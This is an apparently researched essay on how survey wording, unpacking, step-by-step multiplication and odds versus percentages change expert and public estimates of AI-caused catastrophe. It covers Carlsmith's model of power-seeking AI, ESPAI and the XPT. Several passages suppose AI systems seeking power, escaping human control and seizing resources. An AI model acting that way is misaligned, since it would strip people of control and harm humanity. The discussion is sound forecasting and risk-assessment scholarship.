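Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind on reading it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

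P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, by naming the particular ways in which the event could happen, generally increases its support. In a 1997 extension of the theory, Rottenstreich and Tversky used the example of homicide:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it doesn't" has a support of 19, which makes the judged probability 5%. Suppose also that the separate supports for loss of control, deliberate misuse and a war fought with AI are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, or 1.8 in total. A question that names all three should then get an answer between 5% and 1.8/20.8, which is 8.7%. Listing ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe has the opposite effect. If the list raises the support for "it doesn't" from 19 to 30, the answer drops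 from 5% to 3.2%.

Doctors' judgments follow this pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%.

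The doctors knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were judging was especially likely. People also don't overestimate every outcome they're asked about. When Redelmeier and colleagues described the same patient to 149 medical students, half gave him a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and the other half gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, which adds up to 99%. The excess appears when a question names one outcome and lumps several others together.

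The pull towards 50% described in the section on bins would also make four separate yes-or-no answers add up to more than 100%. But if w, the weight on 50%, were the same for all four questions, it would have to be 0.64 to produce a total of 164%, and no average answer could then be below 32%. The doctors gave dying in hospital an average probability of 14%, so something other than an equal split must have contributed. One possible explanation, from support theory, is that naming an outcome brings to mind evidence for it, while the alternatives stay vague.

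The results of another experiment fit both explanations. Fifty-nine hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. About half of them divided 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50%. The rest had a longer list that named three more diagnoses separately. They gave those three and "none of the above" 69% in total, and their average for gastroenteritis, one of the two original diagnoses, was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. Unpacking would produce this result, but so would a pull towards equal shares, because those possibilities made up one of three categories in the short list and four of six in the long one.

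Unpacking also influenced hypothetical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when a sentence mentioned sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, and 32% did when the sentence also mentioned four more serious conditions. Unpacking had no such effect on the bets in Ding and Feldman's experiments, perhaps because a list of brain diseases gives a doctor a specific reason to order a scan, while a list of stocks gives nobody a reason to prefer one.

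The theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, as they did for the medical students. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed a revised theory to allow for this. Unpacking an event usually raises its judged probability, but we can't assume that it does so for every question or by a fixed amount.

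### When one cause gets more than all causes together

The ESPAI questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment come close to a test of this, because one version names a particular cause. Grace and colleagues report the spread of the answers as well as their averages:

| Version | 2022: answers, mean, standard deviation | 2023: answers, mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149, 15.7%, 22.1 | 1,321, 16.2%, 23 |
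| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 162, 20.5%, 26.2 | 661, 19.4%, 26 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 14.4%, 22.2 |

In both years, the mean answer was higher for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI advances in general. It should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe.

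The standard deviations let us check whether chance could explain this. For two random groups, the standard error of the difference between the means is

SE = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

In 2023 the standard error of the gap was 1.2 percentage points. The gap of 3.2 points is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but there were so few answers that the standard error was 2.7 points, making the gap only about 1.8 standard errors. Weighting the two rounds by their precision gives a gap of 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors. This is considerably stronger evidence than the difference in the share of people answering 10% or more, which was only 1.7 standard errors in 2023.

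Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points, or 1.7 standard errors, so that drop could be luck.

The medians make the violation look bigger than it is. When Grace (2022) first reported a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general, she called the result "weirdly more" and suggested that the median might lie close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%. The 2023 data support her explanation. If ten of the 661 people in the loss-of-control arm had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been 5% in both arms. The means, which don't jump in this way, differ by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2 for the medians.

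Rounding near the median doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because the loss-of-control question drew more high answers as well as more answers of 10%. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points in the general version and 29 in the loss-of-control version. The lower end of that range must lie between zero and the median, so the upper end is between 19% and 24% in the general version and between 29% and 39% in the loss-of-control version.

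Support theory allows this result but doesn't quite predict it. In the theory, the parts together have at least as much support as the whole, but there is no limit on the support for a single part. If "AI advances" brings few definite dangers to mind and "inability to control" brings a vivid one, the part can have more support than the whole. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports a related finding about people's estimates of how often things had happened to them. Their estimates for particular kinds of event added up to more than their estimate for a broader category, even when those kinds covered only part of that category.

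The wording suggests two other explanations. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound as if the inability were a given. A respondent who reads it that way estimates the chance of catastrophe *if* people can't control AI, which is higher than the chance that they lose control and catastrophe follows. A respondent might also blame such a catastrophe on careless developers rather than "AI advances", and so leave it out of her answer to the general question. Her two answers would then be coherent, but only under an odd reading of "causing". The wording "future AI advances, for example through people losing control of AI systems" would help, because it explicitly counts loss of control as one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe and doesn't make it sound like a given.

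Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent across versions. That is fair for judging whether researchers consider the risk negligible, but less fair for calculating a total from separate causes. The mean for loss of control alone is 19.4%, already above the 16.2% that people gave for all causes together, and adding any figure for misuse or war would widen the gap.

Even the general question is partly unpacked, since it names both extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability people gave was for literal extinction, and that the word "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" does. The five-outcome question gives only extinction as an example of "extremely bad", which could be another reason for its lower mean.

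### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known estimate built from steps is by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have seized power from humanity and thereby destroyed its long-term potential. He focused on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and they make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

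| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
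| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls the result unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had last been thinking about. By May 2022, his estimate was above 10%.

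His 5% matches the ESPAI median for future AI advances only by coincidence. His estimate leaves out misuse by people and anything after 2070. The closest ESPAI question, about loss of control, had a median of 10% and no deadline.

### How small errors grow

If six steps each have a 90% chance, the whole chain has a 53% chance, and at 80% each it has a 26% chance. A forecaster who is certain of every step but writes less than 100% to appear modest will therefore end up with a total close to 50% or well below it, depending on how much she lowers each answer.

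Raising each of Carlsmith's six estimates by ten percentage points (and the last to 100%) changes the result from 5.1% to 12.7%. Lowering each by ten points changes it to 1.6%. Few people could say whether the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems is 70% or 80%, but the result is almost eight times as high when all six estimates lean high as when they all lean low.

This happens only if the errors consistently go in the same direction. Multiplying each of six answers by c multiplies their product by c⁶, so if every answer is a tenth too low, the product is about half what it should be. Independent errors partly cancel. If each answer is typically a tenth too high or too low, at random, the product is typically off by about a quarter (√6 times a tenth).

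The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of reasoning that consistently produces low answers. Someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, multiplies them and concludes that the event is very unlikely. Yudkowsky objects that this method can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that went on to happen. Carlsmith himself worries that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises will generally lower the answer.

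He also worries that when people estimate the chance of a later step, they give too little weight to the evidence that the earlier steps would provide. Suppose a forecaster thinks two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI is hard to control and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening. In the other, AI is easy to control and each step has a 30% chance. Before any step has happened, each looks 60% likely. Multiplying six 60% chances together gives 4.7%, but the correct probability that all six happen is 27%, nearly all of it from the world where AI is hard to control.

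To get 27% by multiplying the steps, she has to revise her view after each one. If the first step has happened, she is probably in the world where control is hard, so the second step is 75% likely. The next four are 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% likely, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. This is hard to do with imaginary events. Someone who thinks runaway AI is unlikely to cause a trillion dollars of damage has to imagine that it has, work out what else would be true, and then estimate the chance that things get worse.

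Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if some of the steps don't. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises.

### The case for multiplying anyway

Carlsmith replies that a direct guess can hide the same requirements. If a forecaster gives the catastrophe as a whole a 30% chance, then agrees that none of the six steps is more than 70% likely given the others before it, she has contradicted herself, because six such steps give at most 12%. She can't tell from the steps alone which answer is wrong, but she can recheck each estimate, and someone who disagrees with her can find the step they disagree about. Carlsmith also points out that a bias in one method doesn't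 prove another is better, and that some events do require many things to go a certain way.

In an appendix he restated the argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he already knew the six-step figures and adjusted the numbers to be consistent, and he says the exercise does little to remove possible biases. A real test would need people who had never seen the longer version.

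In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the machine-intelligence researcher Nate Soares puts the probability of catastrophe above 77%, using three steps instead of Carlsmith's six, at 85%, 95% and 95%. In his view, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe takes five successes, each with an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of survival. Multiplying moderate-sounding probabilities then makes catastrophe look likely instead of unlikely.

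Carlsmith's appendix includes "positive" versions about avoiding catastrophe, but these don't answer Soares. They turn each premise into its opposite, so that humanity is safe if any one of them holds, for example if nobody can build the systems or there is little incentive to. Soares wants a list on which *everything* has to hold for humanity to be safe. The choice between the lists depends on whether humanity will be safe unless a series of things goes wrong or only if a series of things goes right, and the rules of probability can't settle that.

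Support theory gives a reason to expect that Carlsmith's layout lowers the answer even before anyone multiplies the probabilities. Each of the six requirements for a catastrophe also points to a way it could fail to happen, such as systems never being built, engineers fixing the dangers or governments containing the failures. The layout therefore unpacks "no catastrophe" into specific possibilities, and in support theory naming each one increases its support.

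But breaking a catastrophe into steps can also make it seem more likely, because the added detail can make the account more convincing. People sometimes judge a detailed event more probable than a broader event that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk, writing that his picture feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that visions of this type are generally wrong. Nobody randomly assigned his readers to a long or a short version, so we don't know which of these effects is larger.

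### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report and give their own estimates. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters nearly the same questions, and their overall estimate was 1%. The table shows the superforecasters' combined answers next to Carlsmith's and those of five reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Christian Tarsney, Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad.

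| | Can build | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Lose power | Catastrophe | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
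| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Some of the range in the totals comes from multiplying the steps' probabilities together. Lifland's probability for each step is at most twice Carlsmith's, but his total is six times as high. Garfinkel gives every step at least 15%, and his total is less than 0.5%.

The question's format does not explain Thorstad's figure, which depends on his answers to two steps. If we replace those answers, 0.1% and 0.5%, with Carlsmith's 40% for each and keep the rest, his total becomes 0.7%. The two answers come from a specific disagreement. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for worrying about power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. He concludes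 that none of the leading defences of that claim establishes a strong enough version. If he is right, the third step should get a very low probability, whatever the format of the question.

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. They did not ask for the probabilities of most of the other steps, so we can't multiply the researchers' answers and compare the product with their direct answers about loss of control.

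The reviews could have provided such a comparison, since reviewers were free to give an overall figure that differed from the product of their step estimates, but almost none did. For most of those who filled in every step, the two figures agree to within rounding. Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, is the exception. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. The gap is in the direction the fallacy would produce, but a person who already suspects that multiplying gives too low a number will naturally state a higher one.

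The superforecasters' six combined answers multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall 1%. This looks like a second case, but the gap may come from combining answers across a group. As with LEAP's conditional dates for AGI, multiplying a group's typical answers need not give the same result as multiplying each member's answers and then taking the typical product. In answer to a more direct question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, which they considered 40% likely. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, again higher than the chain's result, though the deadline is 130 years later and the event doesn't have to follow Carlsmith's steps.

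### Does breaking up a forecast make it more accurate?

The experiments on unpacking show that it changes people's answers, but they give little evidence that it improves them. Most had no correct answer to compare with. In the heart-attack experiment, the doctors' answers could be compared with published survival rates for such patients, and all four groups gave their outcome a higher probability than those rates. The four probabilities added up to 164%, so they couldn't all be right. Asking about the outcomes one at a time therefore made the forecasts worse in at least one respect.

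Redelmeier and colleagues nevertheless recommend unpacking, if people do it evenly. They advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, rather than one specific diagnosis with everything else, and suggest that unpacking the alternatives may reduce overconfidence. They did not test whether following this advice improves doctors' diagnoses. For AI risk, the advice would mean describing the ways of avoiding a catastrophe as fully as the ways of suffering one. Neither ESPAI's extinction questions nor Carlsmith's premises do this.

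Human extinction has no equivalent of the survival rates. Researchers could instead study smaller events. They could ask one random group of forecasters for the probability of an AI development within the next year, ask another for the probability of each step towards it, and score both groups' forecasts a year later. The result might not apply to an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would show whether multiplying the steps' probabilities makes ordinary forecasts too low.

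### Keeping both branches

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a form of decomposition that doesn't need a complete chain. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for events that would change people's minds about the risk of extinction. A forecaster considers the risk both if such an event happens and if it doesn't, so the overall risk is

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction if event) + P(no event) × P(extinction if no event)

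Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will have to destroy an AI system that has seized resources, and that the risk is 15% if this happens. That case contributes 3 percentage points to her total. The other 2 must come from the case where it doesn't happen, so the risk there must be 2.5%. If she had answered 5% for that case too, her answers would have implied a total of 7%, contradicting her original 5%. Carlsmith's chain doesn't include the cases where a step doesn't happen, so his total leaves out any catastrophe that skips a step.

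Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The team turned these into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their probability of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

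McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. In the example above, her estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 10 points and an 80% chance of falling by 2.5 points, so the average size of the change is 4 points. A question about an event that would change her mind completely but has almost no chance of happening gets a low score.

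They compared 13 of their interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question, so no single event on the list would come close to settling the superforecasters' views.

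The scores measure how much people *expect* to learn, and people may be wrong about how they would react, so the comparison doesn't show that trees make forecasts more accurate. The eight raters also had to estimate small conditional probabilities quickly, for events decades away. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the experts they interviewed were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so they can't tell whether this difference came from the groups' training or their opinions.

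Unpacking can also affect estimates made with trees. The interviews asked for events that would change a person's estimate, and someone who has just described several routes to disaster in detail may give each one a higher probability than she would have given disaster as a whole beforehand. The interviewers asked for the overall probability of extinction before anyone had named an event, so that figure came from an undivided question. The first of the 75 questions will have answers in 2030, when the team hopes to check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

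## Percentages or odds for small probabilities

The largest shift in any of these surveys came when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages and showed them examples of rare events. The survey accompanied the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which, from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of human extinction and other disasters. In a post written with the institute, Bridget Williams describes the public respondents as college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, who answered some of the tournament's questions.

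In the first survey, 912 respondents answered in percentages. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says their answers were so close to the tournament participants' that he wondered what the institute had learned by asking superforecasters and experts.

The institute then asked the same sample a different question. To illustrate low probabilities, it gave people ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to express a given risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X. (Strictly, 1 in 20 is a probability, and the odds are 1 to 19, but people usually call both "odds".)

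| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Public, percentages | Public, odds with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

When the public answered in odds instead of percentages, its estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. A government that multiplied the AI estimate by a world population of 8 billion would expect 160 million deaths using the percentage answer and about 270 using the odds answer.

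The AI estimate changed little as a share of the estimate for all causes, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second, so people kept roughly the same view of AI's importance relative to other dangers. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) found something similar in *Judged Lethality* when they asked laypeople how deadly various maladies are, using four formally equivalent ways of answering. The ranking of the maladies was much the same each time, and fairly close to the one in public health statistics, but the absolute estimates varied enormously.

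### Where each scale runs out of room

A respondent who answers in whole percentages has 99 options from 1% to 99%, but only 0% below that. Although 1% is 300,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million, she has to round every probability between them to 0% or 1%. If she considers extinction very unlikely but doesn't want to call it impossible, she writes 1% or 2%.

Respondents could use decimals, and many did. The public's median probability for AI-caused extinction was 0.001% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, a thousand times as high. The typical respondent seems to have moved from "practically zero" to the smallest whole number above zero, though people may have really thought the danger would grow that fast.

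People may also use percentages to express feelings loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked if she put the chance at zero, she said it was maybe 15%.

The equal-share formula from the section on bins shows that a small distortion could produce the first survey's medians. If someone believes the chance of extinction is 1 in 15 million and her answer moves a tenth of the way towards 50%, she writes 5%. For extinction caused by AI, a pull of 0.04, equal to the weakest in Ding and Feldman's experiments, turns 1 in 30 million into 2%, which is 600,000 times higher but only 2 percentage points away on the scale people were using.

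The "1 in X" scale has the opposite problem. Whole values of X offer nothing between 50% and 100%, so someone who considers extinction 70% likely can't say so without a decimal. Small probabilities are easy to express, because X has no upper limit and typing one more zero divides the probability by ten, whether the answer was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Odds also bring different things to mind than percentages do. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader points out that people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for things like elections, where the chances are between 5% and 95%. To this reader, 0.1% feels low but 1 in 1,000 feels high. Health communication experiments support this last point, since people judged a disease risk to be higher when it was written as "1 in X" (such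 as 1 in 200) than when the same risk had a larger numerator (such as 5 in 1,000). If "1 in 1,000" feels too high to a respondent who thinks something is very unlikely, she will keep adding zeros until it feels right.

Answers in the form "1 in X" can be badly wrong when X is large. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the "one in x" chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as around 1 in 50,000, so her first answer was too low by a factor of at least 20. This is one guess by one person, but it shows that giving a rare event as a comparison does not always lower estimates.

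### Separating the format from the examples

The follow-up changed the number format, added a list of examples, and asked people a second time. Someone who has answered 5% and then sees a list of very rare events may suspect that her first answer was too high. The drop of about 5.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for AI is the combined effect of all three changes.

An experiment with four arms could separate the format from the examples, provided that each arm consists of new people:

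| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | As in the first survey (median 2%) | Not tried |
| 1 in X | Not tried | As in the follow-up (median 1 in 30 million) |

In the percentage arm with examples, the list would give lightning as 0.0003% and the coin as 50%. If the format causes most of the drop, answers should be near 1 in 30 million in the odds arm without examples and near 2% in the percentage arm with examples. If the examples cause most of it, these results should be reversed. If both arms stayed near 2%, the drop would require odds and examples together, and if both fell, either would be enough.

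The experiment would not need many respondents. If individual answers had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, 200 people per arm would be enough to estimate the average effect of the format, and of the examples, to within about 0.4 orders of magnitude either way, which is small compared with a drop of 5.8.

One commenter on the institute's announcement expected the rare examples to matter more than the format, but another expected the drop to persist with minimal examples. To test this, one of them proposed comparing percentages with rare examples against odds with everyday ones, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). This comparison would show which effect is stronger but not how large either is.

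*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of ordinary hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without a list of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and seeing the comparisons did not weaken this effect. The comparisons also tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more common hazards less. The format and the examples therefore probably both contributed to the XPT result, though these studies don't show how much each contributed.

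The institute's later work shows that the choice of examples also matters. It asked the public again with the rarest examples removed, and several people chose the lowest number on the new list. Karger suggests that they may be very poor judges of small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 10 million" means "as unlikely as anything you've mentioned", and the researchers set that number when they write the list. An answer of 1% may mean much the same on a scale of whole percentages.

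The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones, and the comparison risks in the 2015 studies reduced that kind of error. But while the known rate of deaths from lightning can help a respondent estimate deaths from bee stings, it can't help her estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The follow-up shows that the public's 2% estimate was not a firm belief, and the estimate of 1 in 30 million may be no firmer.

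### Whether AI researchers would move as far

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already thought through their views on these risks, and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

In an experiment with 62 people, Welsh, of the University of Adelaide, found that irrelevant numbers had less influence on the estimates of people with more expertise (r = −0.46). The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, so most of them can't have limited themselves to whole percentages.

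People who have thought about AI risk for a long time also tend to give estimates far above 1 in 30 million. In a later project, the institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. They also gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by then. Someone who agrees with that 90% but answers 1 in 30 million for extinction has to maintain that such AI would have only about a 1 in 27 million chance of causing extinction this century, which is hard to defend. At the other extreme, 59 people at a summit for those working on existential risks gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100. That group is heavily selected, because few people who consider the risk negligible choose to work on reducing it.

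These arguments apply less well to the typical AI researcher. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common topic, while ESPAI's respondents are mostly people who published at a conference. Publishing on machine learning doesn't give researchers practice in distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

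Even forecasting tournaments give little practice in distinguishing very small probabilities. *Probability aggregation in time-series*, a 2014 paper, describes one in which participants forecast 166 geopolitical events and gave probabilities to two decimal places, so the lowest probability they could give above zero was 1%. The tournament scored forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does. A forecaster who says 1% when the real chance is one in a million adds about 0.0001 to her expected squared error. Saying 60% when the real chance is 70% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A person can therefore reach the top of the leader board without learning to distinguish 1% from one in a million. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters get hardly any feedback on existential risk.

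The stronger reason for caution is the size of the effect in the public survey. A reply to the institute's employee accepted that experts would move less than the public, and superforecasters less still, but pointed out that six orders of magnitude leave a lot of room. Here is what smaller effects would do to the XPT's medians for AI-caused extinction:

| Size of the effect | AI experts | Superforecasters |
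|---|---|---|
| None | 3% (1 in 33) | 0.38% (1 in 263) |
| A factor of ten | 1 in 330 | 1 in 2,600 |
| A quarter of the public's, in orders of magnitude | 1 in 930 | 1 in 7,300 |
| The same as the public's | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 160 million |

If the experts' estimate fell by a factor of ten, the drop would be far smaller than the public's, but it would take the figure most people quote from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' present figure.

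Asking for odds instead of percentages would probably change the mean less than the median, as long as people who gave high answers would give them in either format. In ESPAI, the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was about 16%. If every answer below 10% really meant zero, the median would fall to zero but the mean would stay above 10%. We don't know whether the high answers would stay as high, because nobody has asked these researchers for odds.

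### Attempts to measure small probabilities better

In September 2023 the institute listed this among its research priorities. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A survey question about extinction makes people think about it, so the question may raise the probability it is meant to measure.

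The institute planned to test whether top forecasters with good incentives give tiny probabilities that are consistent with one another, and whether those probabilities are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. It also wanted to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than another, such as being struck by lightning, without requiring a number straight away. A reader suggested first asking for the order of magnitude (such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrowing it down, which wouldn't depend on what people know about lightning.

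Welsh's experiment gives some support to using comparisons. The correlation between people's answers and an irrelevant number they had seen was 0.27 when they estimated a quantity directly, and 0.02 when they answered through a series of more-or-less judgments. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 732 people in which irrelevant numbers had less influence when respondents gave a whole distribution instead of a mean. Asking for a distribution could also help with the date of HLMI, but extinction by 2100 either happens or doesn't, so there is no range of outcomes to spread the probability over.

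By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment for the Forecasting Research Institute on low and moderate probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events than others, but Karger didn't know whether this would hold up. He also said the institute had not yet repeated the public follow-up with superforecasters or domain experts. No such repeat appears to have come out since. The studies the institute announced on the Effective Altruism Forum between July and November 2025 were about biosecurity, the accuracy of the XPT's short-term forecasts, forecasting by language models, and LEAP.

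Karger proposes working up to questions about extinction in stages. Researchers can start with risks that have a known rate, such as death by lightning this year, and see which question format produces the most accurate answers. They can then ask about the chance of being killed by lightning 50 years from now, when today's rate will still be relevant but technology may have changed it. If one format works for both, there would be more reason to use it for AI risk, though applying it to extinction, which has no known rate, would still be a guess.

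## From individual answers to one aggregate figure

The 2047 date for HLMI is based on three answers from each of about 1,700 people. Roughly half of them gave years and half gave percentages. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. They calculated the 2116 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) the same way, and the team has used this method since the 2016 round.

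Curve fitting comes before averaging because an answer of "20 years" can't be averaged directly with one of "30%". Each respondent's curve gives a probability for any year. The curves also make the survey rounds comparable, since "within 10 years" meant by 2026 in the first round and by 2033 in the 2023 round.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

The team uses the gamma distribution, whose CDF starts at zero on the date of the survey and climbs towards 100%:

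F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, from x = 0 to x = t/θ

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines whether it rises at once or after a delay. For each respondent, a computer finds the k and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Each answer adds an equation, F(t) = p, and the gamma curve's two adjustable numbers can generally satisfy only two equations. Sometimes the third answer nearly fits as well. If a respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, the gamma curve through the first two answers reaches 90% after about 53 years. But if the answers are 10, 20 and 150 years, the curve through the first two reaches 90% after only about 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150.

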